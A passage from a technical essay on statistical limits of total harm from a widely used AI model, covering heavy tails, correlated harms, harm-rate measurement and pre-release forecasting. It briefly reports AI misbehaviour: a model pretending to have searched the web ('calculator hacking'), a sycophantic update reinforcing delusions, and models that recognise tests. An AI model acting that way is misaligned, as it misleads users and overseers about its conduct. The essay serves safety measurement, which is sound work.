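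The scenario method, which draws random scenarios and requires the constraint to hold in all of them, does worse. A standard formula gives a number of scenarios large enough to make the solution safe with high confidence. Blanchet and colleagues prove that with that many scenarios, the planner's share of the best profit approaches zero as δ shrinks, whether the tails are light or heavy. For a single Pareto loss with an index of 1.5, δ at 0.1% and 99.999% confidence, the formula gives about 38,000 scenarios, and the planner would typically get about 7% of the best profit.

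Heavy tails also make the result depend on the largest loss that happens to be drawn. With a tail index of 1.5, the 95th percentile of that loss is about 15 times the 5th percentile, and drawing more scenarios doesn't reduce that ratio. With light tails, the largest loss becomes predictable relative to its size as more scenarios are drawn.

*Efficient scenario generation for heavy-tailed chance constrained optimization* (Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart, 2020) reduces the computation by sampling only from a region that contains the dangerous scenarios. For a problem with 15 quantities and δ at 0.1%, this takes about 2,000 scenarios instead of more than 200,000. The solution's objective value stays within a constant factor of the optimum as δ shrinks.

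### Capping harm on paper and in practice

A developer could make the exponential bound finite again by truncating harm, which means counting any harm above some maximum as that maximum. In the example with an index of 1.5, an average of one user a month suffers more than 10,000. If the developer counts each of these harms as 10,000, Bernstein's inequality puts the probability of a 10% excess below 1 in a quadrillion. The true probability is still 0.6%, because the calculation leaves out the harm above 10,000, which causes the excess. Chen and Wang likewise warn that putting a bound on a model with infinite mean can give misleading results.

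The calculation becomes correct if the product actually prevents harms above 10,000. For example, a developer could limit how much money an AI agent may spend, or require a person to approve large transactions and the deletion of data. Such a cap lowers expected harm by only about 0.7%, so a developer who minimises expected harm has little reason to add it, but it is extremely valuable under a chance constraint. The cap also doesn't have to be very strict. By Bernstein's inequality, a cap of 57,000, about a fifth of the margin, is enough to keep the probability of a 10% excess below 0.1%.

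Product limits work better for money than for injuries, and people may evade them by opening several accounts. Some harms have a natural maximum, but it may be too high to help. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* uses the fact that a company can't lose more than its entire value to calculate a finite CVaR. In the example, a natural maximum of 1 million per user would make Bernstein's inequality valid, but the bound on the probability of a 10% excess would be 65%.

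### Bounding severe harms separately

If the developer can't cap harm, it can choose a level M and treat harms above it separately. Let S_M be the total when every harm above M counts as M. Total harm can exceed the limit only if someone suffers more than M or S_M exceeds the limit, so:

P(S > L) ≤ N × P(X > M) + P(S_M > L)

For a 10% excess in the same example, the best M is about 95,000, and using Bernstein's inequality for the second term gives a bound of about 4.8%. This is eight times the single-case estimate, but it is a valid upper bound if the developer knows the distribution of harm. The bound also suits gradient descent, because the exponential surrogate works for the second term and minibatches can estimate the first, which is a sum over users. However, ordinary samples would contain hardly any severe cases.

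Other bounds, such as Cantelli's, need only a few finite moments, which are averages of powers of the harm. *Concentration and moment inequalities for heavy-tailed random matrices* (2024) describes the Fuk–Nagaev inequality as a generalisation of Bernstein's and Bennett's. Its bound adds an exponential term for ordinary variation to a term for extreme cases. The second term is proportional to N/t^p, where the average of the harm raised to the power p is finite.

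In the example with an index of 3, Cantelli's inequality shows that the probability of an excess above 50,000 is no more than 1 in 3,300. With p at 2.9 and the constants in *Exact Moderate and Large Deviations for Linear Processes* (2011), the Fuk–Nagaev inequality lowers this bound to about 1 in 350,000. The actual probability is about 1 in 125 million. For an excess of 5,000, however, Cantelli's bound is tighter, at 3% compared with more than 50% for Fuk–Nagaev.

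Deo and Murthy examine constraints that must hold for every distribution with given moments. They find that the cost of meeting these constraints becomes exponentially higher than necessary as the permitted probability of violating them shrinks. If the planner knows the distribution of each source of risk, the extra cost is at most a constant or logarithmic factor. A developer therefore has a strong reason to study the tail of the harm distribution rather than rely on moments alone.

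### Estimating the tail from few cases

The standard tool is the Hill estimator, which uses the k largest harms on record. Write X_(1) for the largest harm, X_(2) for the next largest and so on. The estimate of the tail index is:

â = 1 / [(1/k) Σ log(X_(j)/X_(k))], summing over j from 1 to k

The standard error of the estimated index is roughly a/√k, where a is the true index and k is the number of severe cases. With 25 severe cases and a true index of 1.5, estimates would usually fall between 0.9 and 2.1, so the developer couldn't rule out either an infinite mean or a finite variance. Smaller errors also matter, because with 1 million users and a margin of 300,000, the probability of exceeding the limit is about 8% if the index is 1.3 but 0.05% if it is 1.7.

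Including more cases reduces the random error, but moderate harms may not follow the same power law as extreme ones. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the data and looking for a range of k, the number of cases included, over which the estimate is stable. There is such a range for the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the index is about 0.85, but not for data on AT&T shares. If only the top 1% of incidents are used, 2,500 must be recorded to get 25 severe cases.

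Severity ratings can completely hide a heavy tail. If each extra point on the scale means ten times as much harm, harms that follow a Pareto distribution produce scores with a thin, exponential tail. If the scale stops at 5, the scores also have a maximum. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities then apply to the total score, but we can infer very little about total harm from them.

Some of the main data on AI harms are severity ratings, which show which harms are worse but not by how much. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses such ratings for about 1,500 incidents from an MIT dataset. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, competition between AI developers had the same average severity rating (3.49 out of 5) as AI capabilities that could cause mass harm. The experts' average probability of catastrophic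 harm between 2025 and 2030 was 16.6% for competition and 21.5% for the capabilities, although the confidence intervals overlap. To detect a heavy tail, a developer has to record amounts, such as dollars lost or days spent in hospital, at least for the worst cases.

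## What if users' harms share a cause?

The concentration inequalities so far assume that one user's harm is independent of another's. In practice, one wrong answer about a medicine may harm a whole family, and a faulty update may raise the risk for every user at once. Dependence within small groups requires a wider safety margin but leaves total harm fairly predictable. A shared cause that affects every user can keep total harm unpredictable no matter how many users the model has.

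### Families and workplaces

*Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* (Janson, 2002) extends the exponential bounds to sums in which each quantity depends on only a few others. A graph represents the dependence, with a point for each user and a line between any two users whose harms may be related. Each user's harm must be independent of the harms of everyone they share no line with. D is one more than the largest number of lines at any point, so D is 4 if users live in households of four and have no other links.

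For rare yes-or-no harms that all have the same probability p, Janson's bound is almost exactly:

P(S ≥ L) ≤ exp(−d² / (2D(Np + d/3)))

Here d is the safety margin. The bound is Bernstein's inequality with the exponent divided by D. To prove it, Janson divides the users into D groups of nearly equal size, with no linked users in the same group. With households of four, each group contains one member of every household. Users within a group are independent, so the usual bound applies to each group's total. Janson then combines the groups using the fact that the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials.

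A slightly tighter version divides the Chernoff exponent by D instead. In the running example (100 million users, 1,000 expected harms and a limit of 1,100), households of four reduce the exponent from 4.84 to 1.21, which raises the bound from 0.79% to 30%. If the members of a household were always harmed together, the true probability would be about 5.5%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the developer would have to reduce expected harms to about 870, compared with 981 for independent users. The effect is the same as having a quarter as many users who each suffer four times as much harm, so the gap needed between expected harms and the limit still shrinks relative to the limit as more households join.

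Janson's bound can be loose when only a few quantities are linked. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) gives an example with nine quantities between 0 and 1, where three are linked to one another and the other six are independent. Janson's version of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the sum exceeds its mean by d at exp(−2d²/(DN)). With D = 3, N = 9 and d = 4, the bound is 31%, compared with 3% if all nine were independent. It is this high because the factor D multiplies all nine quantities, although only three are linked. Treating the linked three as a single quantity between 0 and 3 replaces DN = 27 with 3² + 6 = 15, which lowers the bound to 12%.

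A single large group can make the bound useless, because D depends on the most connected user. If one employer gives 10,000 workers the same AI agent, D is at least 10,000 and the bound is above 99.9%. The developer would do better to treat that employer as one user who can suffer very large harm. Janson also warns that the method is wasteful when dependence is weak, because the graph shows which users are linked but not how strongly.

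### A correlation of 2.5 in a million

The covariance of two users' harms is the average product of their deviations from their means. If both harms have variance σ², their correlation ρ (rho) is the covariance divided by σ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. With N users and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, there are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so:

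Var(S) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Dividing by N² gives the variance of average harm per user:

Var(S/N) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks toward zero as users are added. The second, ρσ², is the risk floor, which doesn't depend on the number of users.

With 100 million users, a correlation of 1 in 100 million between each pair of users doubles the variance of total harm. Suppose a shared cause multiplies every user's risk by the same random number W each month, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and users are independent once W is known. The covariance between two users is p² times the variance of W, or 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.25. Each user's variance is about 10⁻⁵, so the correlation is about 2.5 in a million. The variance of total harm is therefore about 251 times what it would be if users were independent, and its standard deviation rises from 32 to about 500.

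A developer could hardly detect such a small correlation by comparing pairs of users, but could see it in a few months of totals if W changed from month to month. A rare shared cause is harder to notice because it may never have occurred during the period recorded.

The probability of exceeding the limit depends on the shape of W's distribution as well as its spread. If W follows a gamma distribution, which is often used for positive quantities with a longer tail above the mean than below it, the probability of exceeding 1,100 harms is about 36%. Reducing that to 0.1% requires cutting expected harms to about 337, compared with 1,002 if users were independent. The normal formula with the corrected standard deviation would permit about 431 expected harms, but under the gamma distribution the probability of exceeding the limit would then be about 0.9%.

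### What remains with very many users

De Finetti's theorem explains why adding users doesn't remove the risk from a shared cause. It applies to an endless sequence of users who are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change any probabilities. Such a sequence behaves as if a distribution of harm were first picked at random and each user's harm were then drawn independently from it. As users are added, the law of large numbers brings average harm per user close to the mean of that distribution, M, but M is itself random.

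If the limit grows in proportion to the number of users, so that L/N stays the same, then as N increases:

P(S/N ≤ L/N) → P(M ≤ L/N)

This holds if M has no chance of equaling L/N exactly. For independent users with a known harm rate, M is a constant, so the limiting probability is 0 or 1. In the gamma example, M is W times 1 in 100,000, so the probability of compliance stays near 64% at any scale. With 100 times as many users and a limit of 110,000, the developer could permit about 33,700 expected harms, still only 31% of the limit, compared with 99% for independent users.

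For a very widely used model, whether the chance constraint holds therefore depends almost entirely on the distribution of the random mean M. M can also be uncertain because the developer has measured the harm rate poorly, but even perfect measurements would not remove the faults and events that change everyone's risk.

### Evidence from simulated traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly seven language models trade a financial asset. They gave each model the same 64 scenarios, which varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across models.

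The leftover behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not bring this below 0.010, so about half of the variance was a risk floor. More capable models were also more alike, while having the same developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models and so are not independent, which weakens the evidence for the link with capability.

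Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With neutral commentary, the models kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did. In another condition, every model received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When models made up the whole market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The experiment used three models, with three runs for each setting.

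The simulations show that acting alike can help when shared information is right and do damage when it is wrong, but they don't give a correlation that a developer could put into the formula for total harm. The researchers measured how similarly models responded to the same scenario, whereas two users are harmed together only if they also face related situations. In the misinformation test, the researchers created that shared situation themselves. Traders also affect one another through the price, while a bad medical answer to one user usually doesn't affect the next. The experiments varied the models' share of the market but didn't test whether the floor persists as the number of traders grows.

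The similarity is greater in one respect for users of a single model, because they all get answers from the same parameters. Whether this makes their harms correlated depends on how often a fault affects many of them in the same month.

### Why insurers worry about one upstream model

Insurers face the same problem when many of their customers rely on one AI developer, because many losses could occur together. They call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. One of its examples of a shared cause is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering and agreeable and reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic.

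*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found several products that publicly offer cover for invented facts or biased decisions, where losses are often independent, but none that covers the combined losses when one model's failure harms many insurers' customers. Insurance relies on losses being independent, and losses from such a failure are not. A premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay.

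Investors share hurricane risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a storm meets set conditions. Leung and colleagues explain that AI has no agreed trigger of this kind, since an outage or a withdrawn update may not closely track the losses. For now, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers manage accumulation risk by excluding large upstream failures and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. These measures protect insurers but don't lower total harm.

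Neither paper has enough claims data to estimate a correlation, and several contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work for companies that sell insurance. The two papers still identify causes that a developer should include in its scenarios, such as faulty updates, attacks that work on every copy of a model and failures at a cloud provider. Errors can also spread between AI agents that interact, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes among "network effects".

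### Training against scenarios

Nemirovski and Shapiro's exponential method needs independent quantities, so the developer has to fix the shared cause before applying it. Let Z stand for the shared cause, and let each possible value z be a scenario with probability π_z. Then:

P(S > L) = Σ π_z P(S > L | z)

Within a scenario, users are independent, and the Chernoff bound applies with that scenario's harm rates and its own value of s. The developer can choose a set A of scenarios that the model must withstand, and use:

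P(S > L) ≤ P(Z is not in A) + the largest P(S > L | z) for any z in A

In the gamma example, the developer might allow 0.095% for values of W outside A and 0.005% for chance variation within it. A would then contain every W up to about 3.28. Using the Chernoff bound, the developer could accept about 959 expected harms in the worst scenario in A, or 292 on average across all scenarios. Applying the bound to the total without separating the scenarios would lower that average to about 263, while the exact calculation gives 337.

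When the developer uses minibatches, the software must draw a scenario W first and then simulate all the users in one estimate under it. If it draws a new W for each user, the variation between scenarios averages out, and the surrogate gives the old bound of 0.79% when the true probability is 36%. The developer should estimate the surrogate separately for each scenario and adjust the training step to correct the scenarios that are over the limit.

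With many users, the model will almost certainly pass or almost certainly fail in most scenarios. The constraint then largely becomes a choice of which scenarios to give up on. Suppose a faulty update raises everyone's risk by half, and a much rarer failure raises it tenfold. With a limit of 1,100 and α at 0.1%, the scenario method permits:

| Scenario | Probability | Expected harms permitted |
|---|---|---|
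| Ordinary month | 95% | 668 |
| Faulty update | 4.95% | 1,002 |
| Severe failure | 0.05% | 6,680 |

The severe failure's probability uses up half of α, but value at risk ignores the failure's size. This flaw is much more serious when users' harms share a cause than when they are independent. Capping CVaR at 1,100 would take the harm in severe months into account, but if the developer could only scale all three figures together, it would also cut the permitted total in an ordinary month to just under 190 harms. Preventing the severe failure, or shutting the model down quickly when it occurs, would reduce the model's usefulness far less.

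Drawing scenarios at random, as in Nemirovski and Shapiro's investment problem, would be an impractical way to get a guarantee here. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α and to the number of quantities being chosen, so a model with 1 billion parameters and α at 0.1% would need about 19 trillion scenarios. The guarantee also assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex. Random scenarios can still help with training if the developer has a realistic estimate of how likely each one is.

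### Dividing users among several models

If a shared cause is a fault in one model, a developer could limit its reach by serving users with several different models. Ross and colleagues split the leftover behaviour of each model into a part shared within its family, a part shared by all models and a part of its own. With users divided equally among k families, the risk floor becomes:

(variance shared within a family)/k + variance shared by all families

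In the gamma example, dividing use equally among four models with independent multipliers would halve the standard deviation of the overall multiplier to 0.25. For a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, the permitted number of expected harms would rise from 337 to about 563. If half of each multiplier's variance came from causes that affect all four models, such as a news event, the permitted number would rise to only about 410. Capable models from different developers have been found to behave alike, which suggests that this shared variance may be considerable.

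Splitting users among several models can even make exceeding the limit more likely if the safety margin is too small to cover the extra harm from one faulty model. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a faulty update that raises its users' risk by half, and expected harms are otherwise 1,000. With one model and a limit of 1,100, the probability of exceeding the limit is about 5%. With four models, a single fault raises the expected total only to 1,125, but that is still over the limit. The chance of at least one fault is about 19%, so the probability of exceeding the limit rises to about 15%. If the limit is 1,200, the total usually stays within it after one fault, and using four models lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.5%.

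*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that most companies that build applications keep a backup model from another developer ready. The backup can take over when the main model goes offline, but an overly agreeable model keeps running normally, so someone has to notice the harm before the company switches.

### Releasing an update in stages

A developer can also release an update to a small share of users first and expand it only if the results are good. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) does this under a chance constraint on the total damage over all stages. The developer sets a budget for damage and a permitted probability of exceeding it, then divides that probability among the stages. After each stage, the paper's algorithm updates its estimate of the new version's effect and calculates how many people can receive it next.

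If m people receive the update, the variance of the total effect has one term proportional to m, from differences between individuals, and another proportional to m², from uncertainty about the average effect, which they all share. Releasing the update to few people at first keeps the second term small until the developer has learned more about the average effect.

Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases in each of several settings. They allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the budget, and the actual rate was about 1.2%. The method also worked when individual results did not follow a normal distribution. It failed when the update's effect grew worse from one stage to the next, because the algorithm relied on results that were already out of date.

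Rare harms also make the early stages slow. If 1 million people receive an update for a month, the expected number of harms is 10 at the running example's rate and 15 at a rate 50% higher, a difference too small to detect reliably. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the increase would need about 5.4 million people for a month. If the update did raise the rate by 50%, it would cause about 27 extra harms during the test, compared with 500 if everyone had received it for that month. This calculation assumes the developer already knows the normal harm rate and learns of each harm promptly.

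Staged release works well for faults that are present from the start. It offers little protection against a news event that changes what everyone asks, or an attack discovered after the release is complete. To handle these, the developer has to keep part of the limit in reserve and be able to restrict or withdraw the model while the harm is still growing.

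## How well can the harm rate be measured and corrected?

An error in the estimated harm rate applies to every user, as a shared cause of harm does, so adding users does not average it out. To keep total harm under a limit with high probability, the developer has to measure the rate accurately, leave a wide margin for error, or notice and correct excess harm while people are using the model.

### A margin for measurement error

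Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be above or below the developer's estimate and has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. If the typical error is a factor of 3, the true rate has about a two-in-three chance of being between a third of the estimate and three times it.

With probability α, the true rate is more than 3^z times the estimate, where z again satisfies Φ(z) = 1 − α. If α is 0.1%, z is 3.09 and 3^3.09 is about 30, so the estimate can be at most about a thirtieth of the limit. In the running example (100 million users and a limit of 1,100 harms), the developer could allow an estimated total of only 37 harms, compared with 1,002 if it knew the rate exactly.

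| Typical error factor | Limit ÷ estimate, α = 1% | Limit ÷ estimate, α = 0.1% | Estimated harms permitted, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 314 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 129 |
| 3 | 13 | 30 | 37 |
| 5 | 42 | 145 | 8 |

Reducing the typical error in the measured harm rate from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2 lets the developer permit 3.5 times as many harms without raising the chance of exceeding the limit.

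### How many cases a test needs

If the harm rate is p, the probability of finding no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 representative cases with no harm. For a monthly limit, a case is one person's use over a month. If people have 30 conversations a month on average, the developer has to check about 9 million conversations.

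Many acceptable models would fail this test. A model with half the permitted rate would cause no harm in 300,000 cases only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow for a few harms, but telling two similar rates apart takes far more data. In the running example, the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the limit corresponds to 1.1 in 100,000. A test with a 5% chance of passing a model at the limit and a 5% chance of failing the model in the example would need about 114 million cases, which is more than the model's number of users.

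The figure of 300,000 also assumes that the developer recognises every harm. If its grader catches half of them, finding none rules out only rates above 2 in 100,000.

### Simulating a deployment before release

Safety tests often use prompts that developers picked because they are difficult, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. An automatic grader then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools. The rate of misbehaviour in these answers serves as a forecast, which OpenAI tests after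 release by running the same grader on a sample of real answers.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the later rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

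To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after its release. Because the conversations now matched, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. They suspect the main reason was that the simulation used a different sampling system from the real product, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

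The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 imply a typical error factor of about 2.4. Under the lognormal assumption, setting α to 0.1% would then require a margin of about 15 times. Calculator hacking, which was underestimated by a factor of 21, would have exceeded that margin. Without that category, the typical factor is about 1.7, and a lognormal distribution with that spread would make a 21-fold error almost impossible. Large errors are evidently more common than the lognormal model implies. All five errors greater than a factor of 2 were underestimates.

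Forecast errors in separate categories partly cancel in a total of all categories. The 20 forecasts add up to 1,222 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual total was 1,444, only about 1.2 times as many. But most of these cases are common faults such as overstating certainty. A harm limit would weight each category by how much harm it does, so a rare category could make up most of the weighted total. The actual rate of help with extremism, for example, was 4.6 per 100,000, about 3.5 times the forecast of 1.3.

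A developer could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, this assumption did about as well as simulation on average, according to the statistical score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. But simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, and these are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

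Simulation has a further advantage if models behave better when they recognise a test, because simulated conversations are harder to tell from real use. When asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

AI agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the replies an agent would get from them. A judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original code and past replies.

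Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In a separate analysis by OpenAI, 95% of WildChat predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate. If those errors were lognormal, the typical error would be a factor of about 3.4.

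None of this solves the problem of sample size. Williams and colleagues calculated that 700,000 conversations would reliably reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them, assuming that their audit finds anything that appears at least ten times. A fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would appear about seven times in that sample on average, and would have only a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times.

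### Estimating rare harmful answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness in its choice of words, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

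Ten thousand answers per request is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead draw answers from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the real model, q(y) its probability under the less safe version, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then:

probability of harm = E_q[h(y) p(y)/q(y)]

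The subscript q means that the average is over answers from the less safe version. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the real model and 1 in 10 under the less safe version. About 50 of 500 answers from the less safe version would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate would be (50 × 1/1,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the developer would most likely see no harmful ones. In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

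The result is a probability for one exact request. Small changes in wording often shifted this probability by several orders of magnitude when another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of harm rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful wording. The harm rate of a deployment is an average over everything people ask, so a developer also needs to know how often people use each kind of wording. Angell and colleagues used small, fixed sets of prompts, and they say a realistic model of users would be a valuable next step. They also warn that the automatic judges make mistakes.

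Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. For each test prompt they estimate p, the probability of the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

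One method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts. Its forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86% of the tests on dangerous requests. They were too low for the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for another method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The probability that a whole deployment produces a particular harmful text at least once is closer to total harm, but forecasts of it were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even when they started from 1,000 prompts.

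Developers can use such forecasts to anticipate failures that will appear at scale, but a 20-fold error is far too large for setting a safety margin. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most, and they drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. They did not test what happens when people change how they use the model.

### Counting rare conditions

After release, a developer can search real conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that both figures might change substantially as its methods improved.

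One reason is that a rare condition produces few true cases for a detector to find, while the many unaffected users give it a great many chances to be wrong. If a share p of users has the condition, the detector finds a fraction r of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, then the share it flags is:

m = rp + f(1 − p)

The true share of affected users, p, is (m − f)/(r − f), where m is the share of all users the detector flags, r is the share of true cases it finds, and f is the share of unaffected users it wrongly flags. Suppose the detector finds 80% of true cases and flags 0.07% of users. If it never flags anyone wrongly, the true share is about 0.09%. If it wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 unaffected users, the true share is about 0.025%, and if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,400, there may be no true cases. The developer would have to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths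 of a percentage point to tell these possibilities apart.

The problem is worse for the running example's harm rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that finds every harm but wrongly flags 1 user in 10,000 would report about 11 harms per 100,000 users, 11 times the true number. Careful review of each flagged case can remove many of these errors, but experts disagree. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were acceptable agreed 71–77% of the time.

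OpenAI's figures measure how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and the model may have helped some of them. At the 0.15% rate, 100 million weekly users would include 150,000 people with explicit suicidal indicators. If the model made things worse for 1% of them, it would harm 1,500 people, but we cannot tell from the prevalence figure whether the true share is 0.01%, 1% or 10%.

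In principle, the developer could compare people who have access to the model with a random group who do not. But detecting a 1% relative increase in a condition that affects 0.15% of people would require about 144 million people in each group, with a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of a false negative. For rare harms, the developer therefore has to examine individual cases and judge what the model contributed.

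### Choosing the model with the lowest score

Suppose a developer tests ten models on 1 million user-months each, and all ten have the same true rate of 1 harm per 100,000 user-months. The expected count is ten harms per model, but counts vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten averages about 5.5. A developer that releases the model with the lowest count and reports that count will, on average, underestimate the model's harm by almost half, even though each test was unbiased.

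The bias grows with the size of the errors. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 3, independently of the others, the lowest of ten estimates is typically more than five times too low. The bias also grows with the number of models compared, and gradient descent in effect compares a vast number of models by their measured harm.

Testing the chosen model again on new data, as HC-RLHF does with its held-out test, removes the part of the bias that comes from chance. It does not remove errors that both tests share. If a grader overlooks harmful advice when it is written in a confident, professional tone, training against that grader will favour that tone, and a new test with the same grader will also miss the harm. The developer needs a second measure that was not used in training or selection, such as human review or reports of actual injuries.

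### The low-stakes argument

Even a poor initial estimate may do limited damage if the developer keeps correcting the model. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "low stakes" setting, in which any small number of decisions matters little and people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

In such a setting, the developer does not have to anticipate every difficult case. When people start using the model in a new way, it may behave badly for a while, but the developer trains it on the new cases and it adapts. Because each decision matters little, the total harm from these periods stays small. This leaves only the problem of finding a good training objective, which is why Christiano proposed working on this setting first.

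Many small harms to separate users fit this description well. The argument also has a mathematical counterpart, a regret bound. Regret is the harm a changing model causes over T rounds minus the harm the best fixed model would have caused.

Let h_t(θ) be the expected harm in week t with parameters θ, and let θ* be the best fixed choice. Each week the developer takes a step of size η (eta) against the gradient g_t, and returns to the nearest permitted parameters if the step leads outside them. If no gradient is longer than G, the squared distance to the best choice satisfies:

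‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η g_t · (θ_t − θ*) + η²G²

If h_t is convex, the extra harm in week t, h_t(θ_t) − h_t(θ*), is at most g_t · (θ_t − θ*). A week with much extra harm therefore also brings the parameters much closer to the best choice, and this cannot go on for long. Adding up the weeks, with D as the greatest distance between any two permitted choices, gives:

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

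With η set to D/(G√T), the bound is GD√T. If GD is 200 harms a week, regret after one year is at most about 1,440 harms, an average of 28 a week. After four years it is at most about 2,880, an average of 14 a week. The bound on the weekly average keeps shrinking towards zero as T grows.

Christiano aims for a bound proportional to ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can matter and k is the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on it. ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before the developer corrects it, and stakes are low when this is small compared with everything at stake. The proof does not cover neural networks, because they are not convex. Christiano expected a similar result in practice because he thought gradient descent should be compared with the best model it can learn.

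A regret bound is weaker than a harm limit because it limits harm only relative to the best alternative, which may itself exceed the limit. It also allows a whole year's regret to fall in one month. Over a four-week month, the bound in the example is 400 harms, more than a third of a limit of 1,100.

The best model can also change. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which proposes a system for monitoring and regulating AI risk, derives a regret bound for this case. The bound has an added term of G√T times the total distance the best model moves. If use changes slowly, average regret still shrinks, but after abrupt changes the bound may guarantee very little.

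### When harms depend on the past

The independence assumption behind the Chernoff bound fails when a model changes in response to earlier harm, because whether the thousandth user comes to harm may then depend on what the developer learned from the first 999. A bound by David Freedman covers this case. *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* (2011) describes it as the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality. A martingale is a running total whose next change averages zero given everything so far.

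Put the users in order of time. For each one, take the actual harm minus the harm expected given all that came before. These differences add up to a martingale. Let V be the sum of their variances, each calculated from the past, and b the largest possible difference. Then the probability that actual harm runs ahead of expected harm by at least d, while V is at most v, satisfies:

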